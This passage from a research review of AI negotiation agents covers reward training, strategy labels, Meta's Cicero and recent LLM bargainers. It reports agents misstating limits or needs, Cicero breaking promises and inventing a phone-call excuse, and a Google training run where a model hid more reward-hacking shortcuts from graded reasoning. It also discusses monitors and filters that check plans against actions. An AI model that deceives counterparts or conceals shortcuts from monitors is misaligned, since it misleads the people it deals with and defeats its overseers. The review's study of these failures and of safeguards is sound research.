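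Some walkaways also had little to do with holding out for a good deal. In one conversation, the selfish agent that had practised against the imitation model asked for two hats and two books, which would have left the person with three balls, worth 6 points to them. The person asked instead for the books, which were worth 4 points to them. The agent answered "i will take the balls and books", although the balls were worth nothing to it, and the person left. It could have repeated its first request or pointed out that the balls were worth having.

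The human test included no imitation-only agent, so the study also cannot show whether reward training with a better partner beats no reward training.

### Labels and partners compared

The agents that He and colleagues trained on dialogue acts still badgered people, and those that Kwon and colleagues trained on dialogue acts badgered their simulated partner. Chawla and colleagues used no labels. Their agents wrote word by word, following the 2017 design, and changing either the partner or the reward was enough to make them concede more often. Labelling moves lets designers inspect and restrict them, but the partner and the reward determine which moves score well. An agent can learn to insist through dialogue acts as easily as through words if insisting scores well in training.

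No study has tested both remedies with people in a way that separates their effects. Such a study would need agents with and without labels, with versions of each trained against an imitation model and against a stubborn partner. Labels may help more once the partner stops rewarding insistence, because hand-written limits on concessions would no longer have to counteract the training.

Practising against a better partner also does not make an agent honest. In one conversation, the selfish agent that had practised against a selfish partner was dividing a book, four hats and two balls with a person. Each hat was worth 2 points to the agent, each ball 1 and the book nothing. The person offered all the hats, worth 8 points to the agent, and the agent answered "i need the hats and the book". It later dropped the book, held out for a ball as well, and finished with 9 points to the person's 7. The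 original offer would have given the person 10. Chawla and colleagues count this as a successful negotiation, and did not measure how often their agents claimed to need items that were worth nothing to them.

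## Strategy labels, stated intents and written reasoning, 2019 to 2026

A dialogue act such as counter(245) records the price a seller asks for, but not how the seller argues for it. From 2019, researchers also labelled tactics, such as offering free delivery or mentioning a family member. Others trained agents on planned moves or written reasons. The best imitation agents with these richer labels gave in less readily than agents that imitated words alone. But the studies of tactic labels did not train agents for reward, so they cannot show whether labels restrain an agent that pursues points. Two experiments outside bargaining give some reason to doubt that labels would, because training weakened the link between what a model wrote and what it did.

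### Labelling how people persuade

Zhou, He and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation*, looked for tactics from negotiation research in CraigslistBargain, a 2018 dataset of price-haggling dialogues. They labelled 200 dialogues by hand and used them to train classifiers for tactics such as embellishing the product or addressing the buyer's concerns. They identified the other tactics with simple rules. For example, a message containing "deliver" counts as a side offer, and one that mentions family members counts as building rapport.

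Their program coaches a human seller. Before each of the seller's messages, it predicts which tactics a seller might use next, estimates how each would affect the final price, and recommends the ones that should raise it. The seller then writes the message. The researchers measured the outcome as

$$r = \frac{\text{sale price} - \text{buyer's target}}{\text{listing price} - \text{buyer's target}}$$

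which is 0 at the buyer's target and 1 at the listing price. They compared three groups of 100 negotiations each.

| | No advice | Fixed list of tips | Advice at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average $r$ | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 66% | 51% | 83% |

In one coached negotiation, the seller listed a truck at $14,500, and the buyer's target was $8,700. The coach kept advising the seller to reject the buyer's offer and propose a new price, and once to add something for free. The seller got $10,750, an $r$ of 0.35. An uncoached seller of the same truck settled for $8,700, an $r$ of 0.

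Coached sellers proposed prices more often than uncoached sellers (1.93 times per negotiation versus 1.32) and closed more deals, whereas reward-trained agents that kept insisting had lost deals. One difference is that coached sellers backed up 96% of their price proposals with another tactic, such as a side offer, compared with 61% for uncoached sellers.

The fixed tips seem to have done more harm than good. Zhou and colleagues suggest that sellers used the tactics at the wrong moments. One tip, to let the buyer name a price first, may also have been bad advice. Waiting has a negative weight in the model that estimates the outcome, which would normally mean that sellers who waited got lower prices.

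Another tip was to tell the buyer that a husband or wife would not accept such a low price. The coach also told the truck's seller, a crowd worker playing a role, to talk about personal experience with the product, and the seller wrote "I always took great care of the truck." The labels record what kind of argument a message makes. The coach recommends the kinds that were associated with high prices in the past, and nothing in the system checks whether an argument is true.

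### Agents that predict a tactic before writing

In the same year, Zhou, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Non-Collaborative Dialog Systems with Explicit Semantic and Strategic Dialog History*, built similar labels into a selling agent that writes its own messages. It produces each reply as follows:

1. Detectors label every message so far with a dialogue act and any of 15 tactics.
2. Two finite-state machines, one for acts and one for tactics, track the stage of the conversation. Each state comes with a probability for every possible next move.
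3. The network predicts, for each tactic, whether the next message should use it.
4. The network writes the reply word by word, using the predicted tactics, the two states and the conversation.

Training rewards correct predictions of both the tactics and the words in the human seller's reply. It also penalises a reply that leaves out a predicted tactic, which should help keep the wording consistent with the plan.

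In one negotiation, a buyer offered $30 for a tyre kit listed at $40. The agent that imitated only words replied, "I can do that." The agent with strategy labels asked for $38.40, after its state machine assigned a 51% probability to proposing a price and 11% to agreeing.

The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The middle column below shows how often the tactics in the agent's reply matched those in the human seller's reply.

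| Version | Tactics matched | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 49.6% | 20.6 |
| Without tactics | 46.5% | 20.5 |
| Without the state machines | 42.3% | 20.5 |
| Without acts or tactics | 36.9% | 20.8 |

Adding dialogue acts to the words-only agent raised the match from 36.9% to 46.5%, and adding tactics as well raised it only to 49.6%. BLEU scores, which measure how close the wording of the replies is to what people wrote, barely differed.

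*DialoGraph* (Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) replaced the state machines with a graph that linked every tactic used so far to all the later ones. The network learned how much weight to give each link. Designers can inspect these weights, which show, for example, that tactics used before the first price proposal have little influence on those used afterwards.

Removing the tactics from this system lowered its BERTScore, which measures how close a reply's meaning is to that of the human reply, from 27.4 to 26.8. Removing the dialogue acts too lowered it to 26.3, and also removing BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, lowered it to 22.7. BERT's general knowledge of language therefore added about three times as much to the score as both kinds of label together.

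In both studies, people also haggled with the agents and rated them from 1 to 5. Prices in the 2021 study use the ratio $r$, while those in the 2019 study are on a normalised scale.

| Study and agent | Labels | Persuasive | Natural | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, words only | No | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.62 |
| 2019, recurrent network | Yes | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.49 |
| 2019, state machines | Yes | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.84 |
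| 2021, words only | No | 2.50 | 4.50 | −2.13 |
| 2021, recurrent network | Yes | 2.81 | 3.36 | −3.68 |
| 2021, state machines | Yes | 3.30 | 3.70 | 0.25 |
| 2021, graph | Yes | 3.58 | 3.75 | 0.49 |

Agents with strategy labels were rated more persuasive in every case, but they did not always get better prices. In both studies, the agents that passed the labels through a recurrent network, much as He and colleagues had done for dialogue acts, sold for less than the words-only agents. The price benefit therefore depended on how the network used the labels.

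The 2021 prices are uncertain because each agent had only about 20 dialogues. A seller who gives the item away scores −2.33 when the buyer's target is 70% of the listing price. An average of −3.68 is possible only if some items had targets much closer to the listing price, where the same discount gives a far lower score. A few of these sales could largely determine the average.

The two studies differ on whether the words-only agent seemed natural. In the 2021 study, people rated it the most natural but the least coherent. Its replies were often generic, such as "Yes it is", and it bargained poorly. Neither table of human results includes an agreement rate, so we cannot tell whether the firmer agents lost more deals.

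### What a tactic label leaves out

*CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,030 dialogues in which two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. Three of the researchers labelled 396 of the dialogues with nine strategies, from small talk to playing down the other side's needs. They agreed well on some labels, such as claims about what one's children need, but much less on "empathy" and "coordination", which they left out of their analysis.

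They trained a model to recognise the strategies, but did not train a negotiating agent. The model recognised small talk well. For rarer strategies, such as admitting that one does not need an item, it found fewer than half the examples or raised many false alarms, and its combined score was below 50 out of 100. An agent trained on these automatic labels would learn their errors too.

Chawla and colleagues also found that when players appealed to fairness or to other people's needs, both sides tended to score lower. But people may appeal to fairness because a negotiation is already going badly, so this doesn't show that the tactic lowers scores.

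In their sample dialogue, water was one player's least valuable item, and before the chat this player had written, "We don't drink water that often." When the partner asked for water, the player replied that it was "a little important to us too" and suggested splitting it or getting more food in return. The claim was not strictly false, because each package of water was worth 3 points to the player (food was worth 5). The researchers labelled this message "coordination", which they class as a cooperative strategy. It could equally be a mild case of feigned interest, and the label does not show whether the player was sincere.

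### Cicero and its planned moves

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, the most ambitious system of this kind. It was developed at Meta, Facebook's parent company, by a team that included Mike Lewis from the 2017 project. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs. They then all move at once, and no promise is binding.

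Cicero's messages depend on an intent, a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. The human games contain messages and moves, but not the players' intentions. Labelling each message with the move that followed would have caused a problem because players often lie. If a player promised support and then attacked, the label would have taught the model to promise support when it planned an attack.

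The researchers got around this in the following way:

1. They used a model to pick out situations in which a player did not seem to be lying about their moves.
2. They trained a second model on these situations to predict both players' moves from their conversation and the board.
3. They applied this model to every human message, using only the conversation up to that point. They added an invented message of agreement at the end, so that the model would predict the moves under discussion.
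4. They trained the dialogue model to write each human message from the predicted moves, the conversation and the board.
5. During play, Cicero's planner supplies the moves instead.

In a small test, these labels matched the message's content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The labels therefore reflect what a message appears to propose, which may not be what its human sender planned.

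To measure the effect of the intents, the researchers compared Cicero's dialogue model with versions that lacked them. Expert players judged one message from each model in 126 situations.

| Dialogue model | Fits the board | Fits the agent's plan | Notably high quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| With the board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
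| With the board and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Adding intents cut the share of messages that did not fit the plan from about 17% to 7%, which is good evidence that a stated plan can influence the wording. The number of high-quality messages also rose, from 37 to 47 out of 126, but chance could more easily explain that increase.

### Keeping the planner close to human play

Cicero chooses its moves with a planner that predicts what each player will do. It assumes that players want to do well but also tend to play as people do. For player $i$, it maximises

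$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected value of the player's position, $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each move, and $\tau_i$ is what an imitation model predicts from the board and the conversation. The last term is the divergence penalty from the work on language drift, applied here to moves instead of words. If the other players' moves are fixed, the best choice is

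$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, \exp\big(u_i(a)/\lambda\big)$$

In an invented example, people in a certain position hold 90% of the time and attack 10%. Holding is worth 0.3 and attacking 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives a 12% chance of an attack, close to the human rate. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the chance rises to 45%, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ the player almost always attacks.

Cicero used this penalty when it practised against itself to learn how much each position is worth. An earlier program that practised without human data became very strong at two-player versions of the game but did badly in games with several people because it had not learned their norms. The penalty is also a way to avoid the 2017 problem of a practice partner that gives in too easily, because Cicero's imagined opponents behave roughly like people while pursuing their own interests.

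Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Only the version with both intents and the penalty played in the league, so the result shows that the whole system worked with people, but not how much either part contributed.

### Did Cicero deceive the other players?

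Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" because of how it writes messages. For the current turn, Cicero bases each message on the move it intends to make. It also filters out messages that make its intended moves seem less likely.

The 2024 survey by Park and colleagues reaches the opposite conclusion. In its main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. In another, an outage interrupted Cicero's replies, and it explained the gap by claiming that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

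Cicero's design allows for both accounts. Its messages reflect its plan when it writes them, but it makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message. It can therefore promise support sincerely, find a better move a minute later and break the promise. When Cicero chooses its final move, it adds to each move's value a small bonus for fitting the conversation:

$$u(a) + 0.003\, \log \tau(a)$$

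Suppose that, after a conversation, the imitation model gives the promised move 100 times the probability of an attack. The bonus for keeping the promise is then only $0.003 \times \ln(100)$, or about 0.014. If values run from 0 to 1, as the league scores do, Cicero will break the promise whenever doing so raises its expected score by about 1.4 percentage points.

Promises about later turns are even less closely tied to the agent's plans, because an imitation model, rather than the planner, supplies the intended moves for those turns. An intent contains only moves, so it can't cover a claim about a phone call at all. In both cases the dialogue model writes what a human player might have written, which may be false because human players of Diplomacy often lie.

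The filters also drop messages that lower the expected value of Cicero's plan, such as an honest message that would warn the victim of a planned attack. Cicero can therefore withhold a plan without lying, and the truthful messages it does send are the ones that help it.

The evidence suggests that intents made Cicero less likely to lie about its next move but did not make it keep its promises. The published results include no count of false statements or broken promises, so it is hard to be more precise. The other players in those games also did not know that they were playing against an AI, but that was the researchers' decision and did not depend on how Cicero generated its messages.

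### Fine-tuning on written reasons

An intent lists a negotiator's moves, and a written reason can also cover why they make a move and what they think the other side wants. A language model can produce such reasons for existing dialogues at little expense, and several recent negotiation projects have prompted or trained models to write a reason before each message.

Testing whether written reasoning helps would require training the same model on the same dialogues with and without it. The AgreeMate project did not make this comparison. It fine-tuned models on artificial dialogues from a language model prompted to reason step by step. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, credit that fine-tuning with fairer deals and more agreements, but the gain could have come from the extra dialogues rather than the reasoning.

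In their own experiments, they fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, to imitate artificial price negotiations, and tested them against a fixed, stronger model. Imitation roughly doubled the share of the available gain that the models captured, though they closed fewer deals. If fine-tuning on suitable examples can change the results this much, a study that adds new dialogues and new reasons together cannot show which of them helped.

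The closest clean test is the comparison of Cicero's dialogue models with and without intents, which used the same 40,408 human games with messages. It tested planned moves rather than reasons, and experts rated single messages, so it gives no scores or agreement rates. In a second comparison, removing the tactics from the 2019 selling agent made only a small difference.

Written reasons will probably help agents less than planned moves, because a move can be checked against the board or the recorded deal, while a reason written afterwards is a guess. Suppose a worker in the 2017 data gave away two hats just to finish quickly. A language model asked to explain the concession might write that the player was building goodwill. An agent trained on this example would learn to make the same poor concession and to justify it with a plausible reason.

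Even the reasons people write for their own preferences may not describe their motives. The players in CaSiNo wrote arguments for their preferences before negotiating, but the researchers had assigned those preferences at random. One player, who valued water most, wrote, "We like to go on runs and it increases the need of this." The player actually wanted water because each package was worth 5 points, at 8.33 cents a point. An agent trained on such reasons would learn to persuade people but not to state its real goals.

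A good experiment would train a third version of the agent on reasons taken from other dialogues. If these mismatched reasons helped as much as the right ones, the benefit would come from something other than their content, such as the extra text the model writes before it decides. All three versions should then bargain with people, and the average score should count failed negotiations as zero.

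### When words and actions come apart

The main objection to relying on a stated strategy is that the agent may not follow it. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, showed how training for reward can cause this even when every instruction is in perfect English. In their computer strategy game, an instructor network picks one of 500 common human instructions, and an executor network carries it out by moving the units. Both networks first learned to imitate people and then trained together to win.

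The executor started to reinterpret the instructions. When told to build a swordsman, it sometimes built a spearman, which is slightly stronger in this game. The mistake helped the pair win, so training reinforced it. The instructions still read well, but they predicted the executor's actions less reliably.

A simple model in the paper shows how two errors can cancel out. An instructor sees a shape and says "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor pushes the button named. The pair succeeds with probability

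$$\theta_I\theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E)$$

because the right button also gets pushed when both go wrong. Suppose the executor starts out obeying 60% of the time, but the instructor names the correct button only 30% of the time. Jacob and colleagues prove that whenever the two probabilities add up to less than 1, training leads the executor to do the opposite of what it is told. The pair ends up with a perfect score, and "push red" means "push blue".

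The proposed remedy pairs one executor with several instructors, each playing under different rules. A private code that suits one set of rules tends to fail under another. In the simple model, adding a second instructor whose correct buttons are reversed eliminates the drift, provided that the executor initially obeys more often than not and both instructors start out the same.

In the strategy game, the remedy reduced the drift but did not remove it. The researchers tested each executor both with the instructor it had trained with and with an instructor that only imitated people and therefore used words in their ordinary sense. The table shows the share of games won.

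| Executor's training | Own instructor | Instructor that imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Three sets of rules | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| One set of rules, three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three sets of rules, three times as long | 90.6% | 67.2% |

The gap between the two columns grew with more training, from 17 to 28 percentage points under one set of rules and from 16 to 23 under three. Some of the gap arises because an instructor that only imitates people gives worse strategic advice. But a direct test, which added up how often the executor built each type of unit when told to build another, also found drift. The total was 2.98 with one set of rules and 1.98 with three.

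The same thing could happen to a negotiating agent that writes a plan and then a message. For example, the agent might write "concede slowly" and then repeat its first demand. If the demand succeeds, reward training strengthens both the plan and the message, even though they do not match. Freezing the part that turns plans into words, as He and colleagues did, keeps training from changing how that part expresses each plan. An ordinary language model writes the plan and the message with the same network, so reward training can change how they relate.

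### Reasoning that omits the shortcut

Training on the reasoning text can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. Google estimated this effect by analysing an existing training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. It looked at how often the model engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The analysis appears in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

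Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts missing from its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If we treat the 26% as a rise in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

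In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This supports the view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence. The run was small, did not feed into any released model and did not involve negotiation. But a developer of a bargaining agent could easily create the same pressure, for instance by penalising reasoning that mentions misleading the other side. The agent might then mislead people just as often while writing about cooperation.

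Some models may also be able to control what appears in their reasoning when asked. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than any current model on a test of this ability.

### What designers can still check

A readable plan still gives designers something to inspect, even if it is not fully reliable. At the end of the Google run, almost two thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its written reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning could have caught many of them, though fewer than at the start. A monitor would not have this information about an agent that writes only its messages.

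Cicero's filter compares each message with the planned moves and discards those that seem to contradict them. On 1,013 messages labelled by experts, it caught 65% of the contradictory messages and discarded 24% of all messages. This check requires a stated plan, because without one there would be nothing to compare the messages with.

This check works as well as it does because Cicero ends each turn by playing the last move it planned. A language model that writes a reason before its message does not have to act on that reason. Designers can therefore rely more on a plan that a program carries out than on one that is only written alongside the action.

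Rules on the action itself are even more dependable. In Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, the models make and accept offers through separate commands and use ordinary messages only to talk, so a program can read every binding price without interpreting any sentences. The researchers found that even leading models sometimes accept deals worse than their own limit. A one-line rule could block these deals regardless of the model's written reasoning.

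Developers can also avoid the problem in the Google run by hiding the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward. That would not be enough on its own, because the executor in the strategy game drifted even though nobody graded the wording of its instructions. Developers would still have to test from time to time whether the agent does what it writes, for example by changing only the plan and checking whether the offer changes.

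Honesty needs a separate check, because a rule on prices cannot verify that a seller really took good care of a truck, and a seller can follow a plan to "build rapport" with either a true story or an invented one. In Deal or No Deal, such claims can be checked against the recorded values. In an open market, a program would need a record of the facts about the item, and could then hold back any message that makes claims not supported by that record.

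## Large language models trained for bargaining reward, 2024 to 2026

The 2017 agents learned both English and bargaining from the same 5,808 short dialogues. A large language model already writes fluent English before negotiation training, so reward training might damage its language less. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups trained such models on negotiation and compared them before and after. Most of the trained models still wrote ordinary English. In several studies, reward training also raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, whereas in 2017 it had lowered that share in negotiations with people. However, only one of these studies included people, and one of the models that bargained hardest closed noticeably fewer deals with a partner it had not trained against.

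### Deal or No Deal with GPT-3.5

Liao and colleagues returned to the 2017 game with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. In most of their experiments the model saw no human dialogues, only the rules and the current scenario. They trained it on its own best games:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games. Each game gives two training examples, one from each player's side.
2. A program works out the average score and keeps only the examples that beat it.
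3. The model learns to imitate those examples.
4. The new model plays another 500 games, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds.

This is a simple form of reward training. The 2017 method gave each word a credit proportional to $r - \mu$, the score minus the average, so a below-average game made its words less likely. Here the credit is 1 if $r > \mu$ and 0 otherwise, so a below-average game drops out of the training data.

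The researchers also changed what the players were rewarded for. If a player's own objects are worth $X$ points and the partner's are worth $Y$, the player's reward is

$$R = X + \lambda Y$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the original game. With $\lambda = 1$ the game is cooperative, and each player receives the sum of both players' points. With $\lambda = -1$ it is strictly competitive, and each player receives their own points minus the other's. A deal worth 6 and 7 points in the original game gives both players 13 in the cooperative version, and −1 and +1 in the strictly competitive one.

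Sixty Mechanical Turk workers played 1,175 games with models from different rounds of training. A failed negotiation counts as zero in the scores below.

| | Original game, against itself | Original game, with people | Cooperative game, with itself | Cooperative game, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Score after training | 5.8 | 4.9 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
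| Agreement rate before | 6.8% | 13.3% | 6.8% | 32.7% |
| Agreement rate after | 96.4% | 76.5% | 91.0% | 64.0% |

(The cooperative score with people is from the best round. It had fallen by the tenth, which the agreement rates describe.)

In the original game, almost all of the model's improvement with people came from reaching agreement more often. Dividing the scores by the agreement rates gives about 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 after. Liao and colleagues also found that scores in completed deals with people did not rise with more rounds of training. The untrained model had often invented objects or submitted invalid proposals, and training mostly taught it to follow the rules. After ten rounds, it did about as well with people as the small 2017 imitation network, which had also reached a deal 76.5% of the time and averaged 4.7 points.

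One variation repeats the 2017 order of training. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 first on 300 of the original human dialogues, all of which had earned points, and then on its own best games. The model averaged 4.8 points with people after imitation alone, and 5.3, 5.7 and 5.5 after one, two and three rounds of training on its own games. In 2017, reward training had lowered the average from 4.7 to 4.3. The new result is encouraging but lacks margins of error and agreement rates. When the model started from games generated by GPT-4 instead of the human dialogues, its average with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6 after one round, so either the training or the measurement was unstable.

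Training failed in the strictly competitive version of the game, where an even deal is worth zero, the same as no deal, so neither player has a reason to accept anything but a win. The models learned to agree with their own copies but did not improve against GPT-4. In early trials they routinely failed to reach agreement with people, so the researchers did not run a full human test.

Both copies of the model learned at once in these experiments. In 2017, this kind of training had turned the messages into strings of repeated words, but GPT-3.5 kept writing readable English. In the original game, it used fewer distinct words and the dialogues became shorter. In the cooperative game, the dialogues grew longer because the models shared their exact values. Some people didn't read those long messages to the end and submitted proposals that did not match.

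Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for a private code to develop, or that stronger language models are less likely to develop one. The choice of training examples probably helps too, because each round trains on text that the previous model wrote and that its partner understood well enough to reach a deal.

The paper also reports that the share of inconsistent messages in the original game fell from 27% to 6%, and contrasts this with the deception reported in 2017. The figure combines false statements about an object's value with impossible proposals and proposals that contradict what the players had agreed. Because the untrained model made many plain mistakes, the fall does not show that the trained model lied less.

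### Imitating a selective bargainer, then rewarding deals

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to haggle over the price of consumer goods. Each side has a private price limit. In about 65% of the scenarios, some price is acceptable to both sides, and in the rest the right outcome is no deal. In the first stage of training, which was supervised, the models imitated filtered negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model whose instructions included tactics such as opening with an aggressive price.

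The researchers then trained the models for reward against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a successor to the 2017 method. The model plays the same scenario eight times, and the credit for negotiation $g$ is

$$\hat{A}^g = \frac{R^g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R^g$ is its reward, $\bar{R}$ the average of the eight and $\sigma_R$ their standard deviation. The 2017 method compared each score with an average across all scenarios, so a poor hand looked like poor play. GRPO avoids this by comparing games with the same item and the same price limits.

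The table shows three results at each stage. The researchers tested each model against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not an opponent in training. The gain is the difference between the two sides' limits.

| Measure | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After imitation and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the gain, completed deals | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
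| | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate when a good deal exists | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller's loss-making sales when no good deal exists | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation taught the models to be selective, so they held out for better prices and, as sellers, mostly stopped selling at a loss. They also learned to adjust to the item's value. On the cheapest items, where there is least room to bargain, the untrained 8B buyer playing against o3-mini got 1.8% of the gain, and the imitation-trained one got 31.5%. Reward training then undid nearly all of these changes. The final models closed more deals than the imitation models in most conditions, but on worse terms. On most measures, they finished within two percentage points of the untrained models.

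Whether selectivity paid depends on the model. The 8B buyer had been so weak that imitation raised its deal rate against GPT-4.1 as well, from 53.5% to 69.8%. Its share of the gain over all negotiations therefore went from about 12% to 28%. The 14B seller lost too many deals. Before training it earned about 38% of the gain overall:

$$0.973 \times 39.4\% \approx 38\%$$

The imitation-trained seller reached a deal in 49.3% of negotiations, so it would have needed 78% of the gain in each completed deal to match the untrained seller. Imitation-trained sellers averaged at most 68% in any price range, so imitating a selective bargainer left this seller worse off than no training.

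The reward had four parts. Three were for well-formed commands and consistent offers, and together they added up to at most 1.5 points whether or not the negotiation ended in a deal. The fourth was the model's share of the gain, between 0 and 1, and it was 0 both for walking away and for a deal at a loss. A seller that agreed to a loss-making price could therefore score as much as one that sensibly walked away, which explains the last two rows of the table.

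A divergence penalty was meant to preserve the models' language by keeping them close to their behavior after imitation training, but it did not preserve how they bargained. Bergemann and colleagues report no measure of fluency, and their study had no human participants.

### Reward without demonstrations

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, left out both the supervised stage and the divergence penalty. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer of products from Amazon listings. If $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the agreed price, the reward is

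$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

A buyer scores 1 for getting the item at the seller's cost and 0 for paying its whole budget or walking away. If the cost is above the budget, any deal earns a negative reward. A buyer that offers more than its budget or breaks the message format gets −1 at once. Unlike the previous reward, this one distinguishes a sensible walkaway from a bad deal.

The seller was a frozen copy of the same model with a rule around it that blocked any sale below cost. Over 60 training steps the buyer played about 30,000 negotiations, and its behaviour changed in four phases:

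1. **Steps 0 to 12.** The buyer stopped opening close to its budget and made much lower first offers, which improved its prices.
2. **Steps 12 to 20.** Its first offers became so low that sellers refused them. Negotiations dragged on and the deal rate fell to its lowest point.
3. **Steps 20 to 30.** It raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered.
4. **Steps 30 to 60.** It lowered them again, but now the deal rate stayed near 90%.

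The second phase looks like the stubbornness seen in 2017. This time the practice partner did not give in, so holding out no longer brought a higher reward, and further training corrected the behavior.

The researchers tested the trained buyer against the seller it had practised with and against GPT-5.4, which was one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. The average reward includes failed negotiations.

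| Buyer | Practice seller: reward | Practice seller: deal rate | GPT-5.4 seller: reward | GPT-5.4 seller: deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (1 trillion parameters) | 0.34 | 91.2% | 0.11 | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning (671 billion) | 0.32 | 91.8% | 0.12 | 92.6% |

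The trained model earned about twice as much as any of the larger ones, but it lost more deals when it faced an unfamiliar seller. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, it failed to reach agreement in a quarter of the negotiations where a deal was possible, compared with about one in eleven when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer. It still earned much more overall because the deals it did close were so much better. When the researchers told its usual seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly everything, the trained buyer's deal rate fell to 77%, 73% and 40%, respectively.

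Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to "advanced persuasion". Their main example is a pair of conversations, both in fluent English, about a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then told the seller its maximum budget was $56 and paid that amount. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30 with the words "I can go no higher", and got the cologne at that price.

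The example provides little evidence about persuasion. The seller mentioned $30 as its lowest price in its first reply, so the buyer may have won by opening low and being patient. Nobody reran the negotiations without the messages to see how much the words contributed. The example does show a change in honesty, since the untrained buyer told the truth about its limit and the trained buyer misstated its limit while it still had $26 to spend.

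The seller was also fairly easy to bargain down. It was instructed to get the highest price possible, but the trained buyer still took 84% of the gain in its average deal. It is unknown whether people would accept such prices, because no people took part.

Four of the same researchers also worked on *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), in which one seller talks privately to several buyers and has a limited number of messages to find out who will pay most. The paper describes untrained language models as "satisficers" that settle too early, and reports that reward training taught the seller to probe the market first. It attributes the gain more to the training than to model size.

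### Where the language still degrades

The most recent of these studies varied the size of the model and the strength of the training. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models as sellers, with no negotiation dialogues to imitate. The sellers bargained over contracts with 7 to 10 terms, such as price, delivery and service plans. They scored between 0 and 1 for a deal and −0.3 for no deal. The study had no human participants. The sellers practised against two GPT models, and the researchers tested them against two other models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra.

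The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model. Training at three times the lowest rate produced gains at every model size. At the lowest rate, the smallest model gained almost nothing, which on its own might have suggested that small models cannot learn to bargain. The table shows results at the tripled rate, except in the last row, which shows the smallest model at ten times the lowest rate. The two columns on the right compare completed deals before and after training.

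| Seller | Score, before and after | First message names terms, before and after | Change in buyer's result | Change in joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.42 → 0.46 | 0.4% → 0.1% | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| 4.5B | 0.43 → 0.52 | 4.4% → 20.7% | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| 12B | 0.53 → 0.60 | 2.4% → 76.6% | −0.04 | +0.04 |
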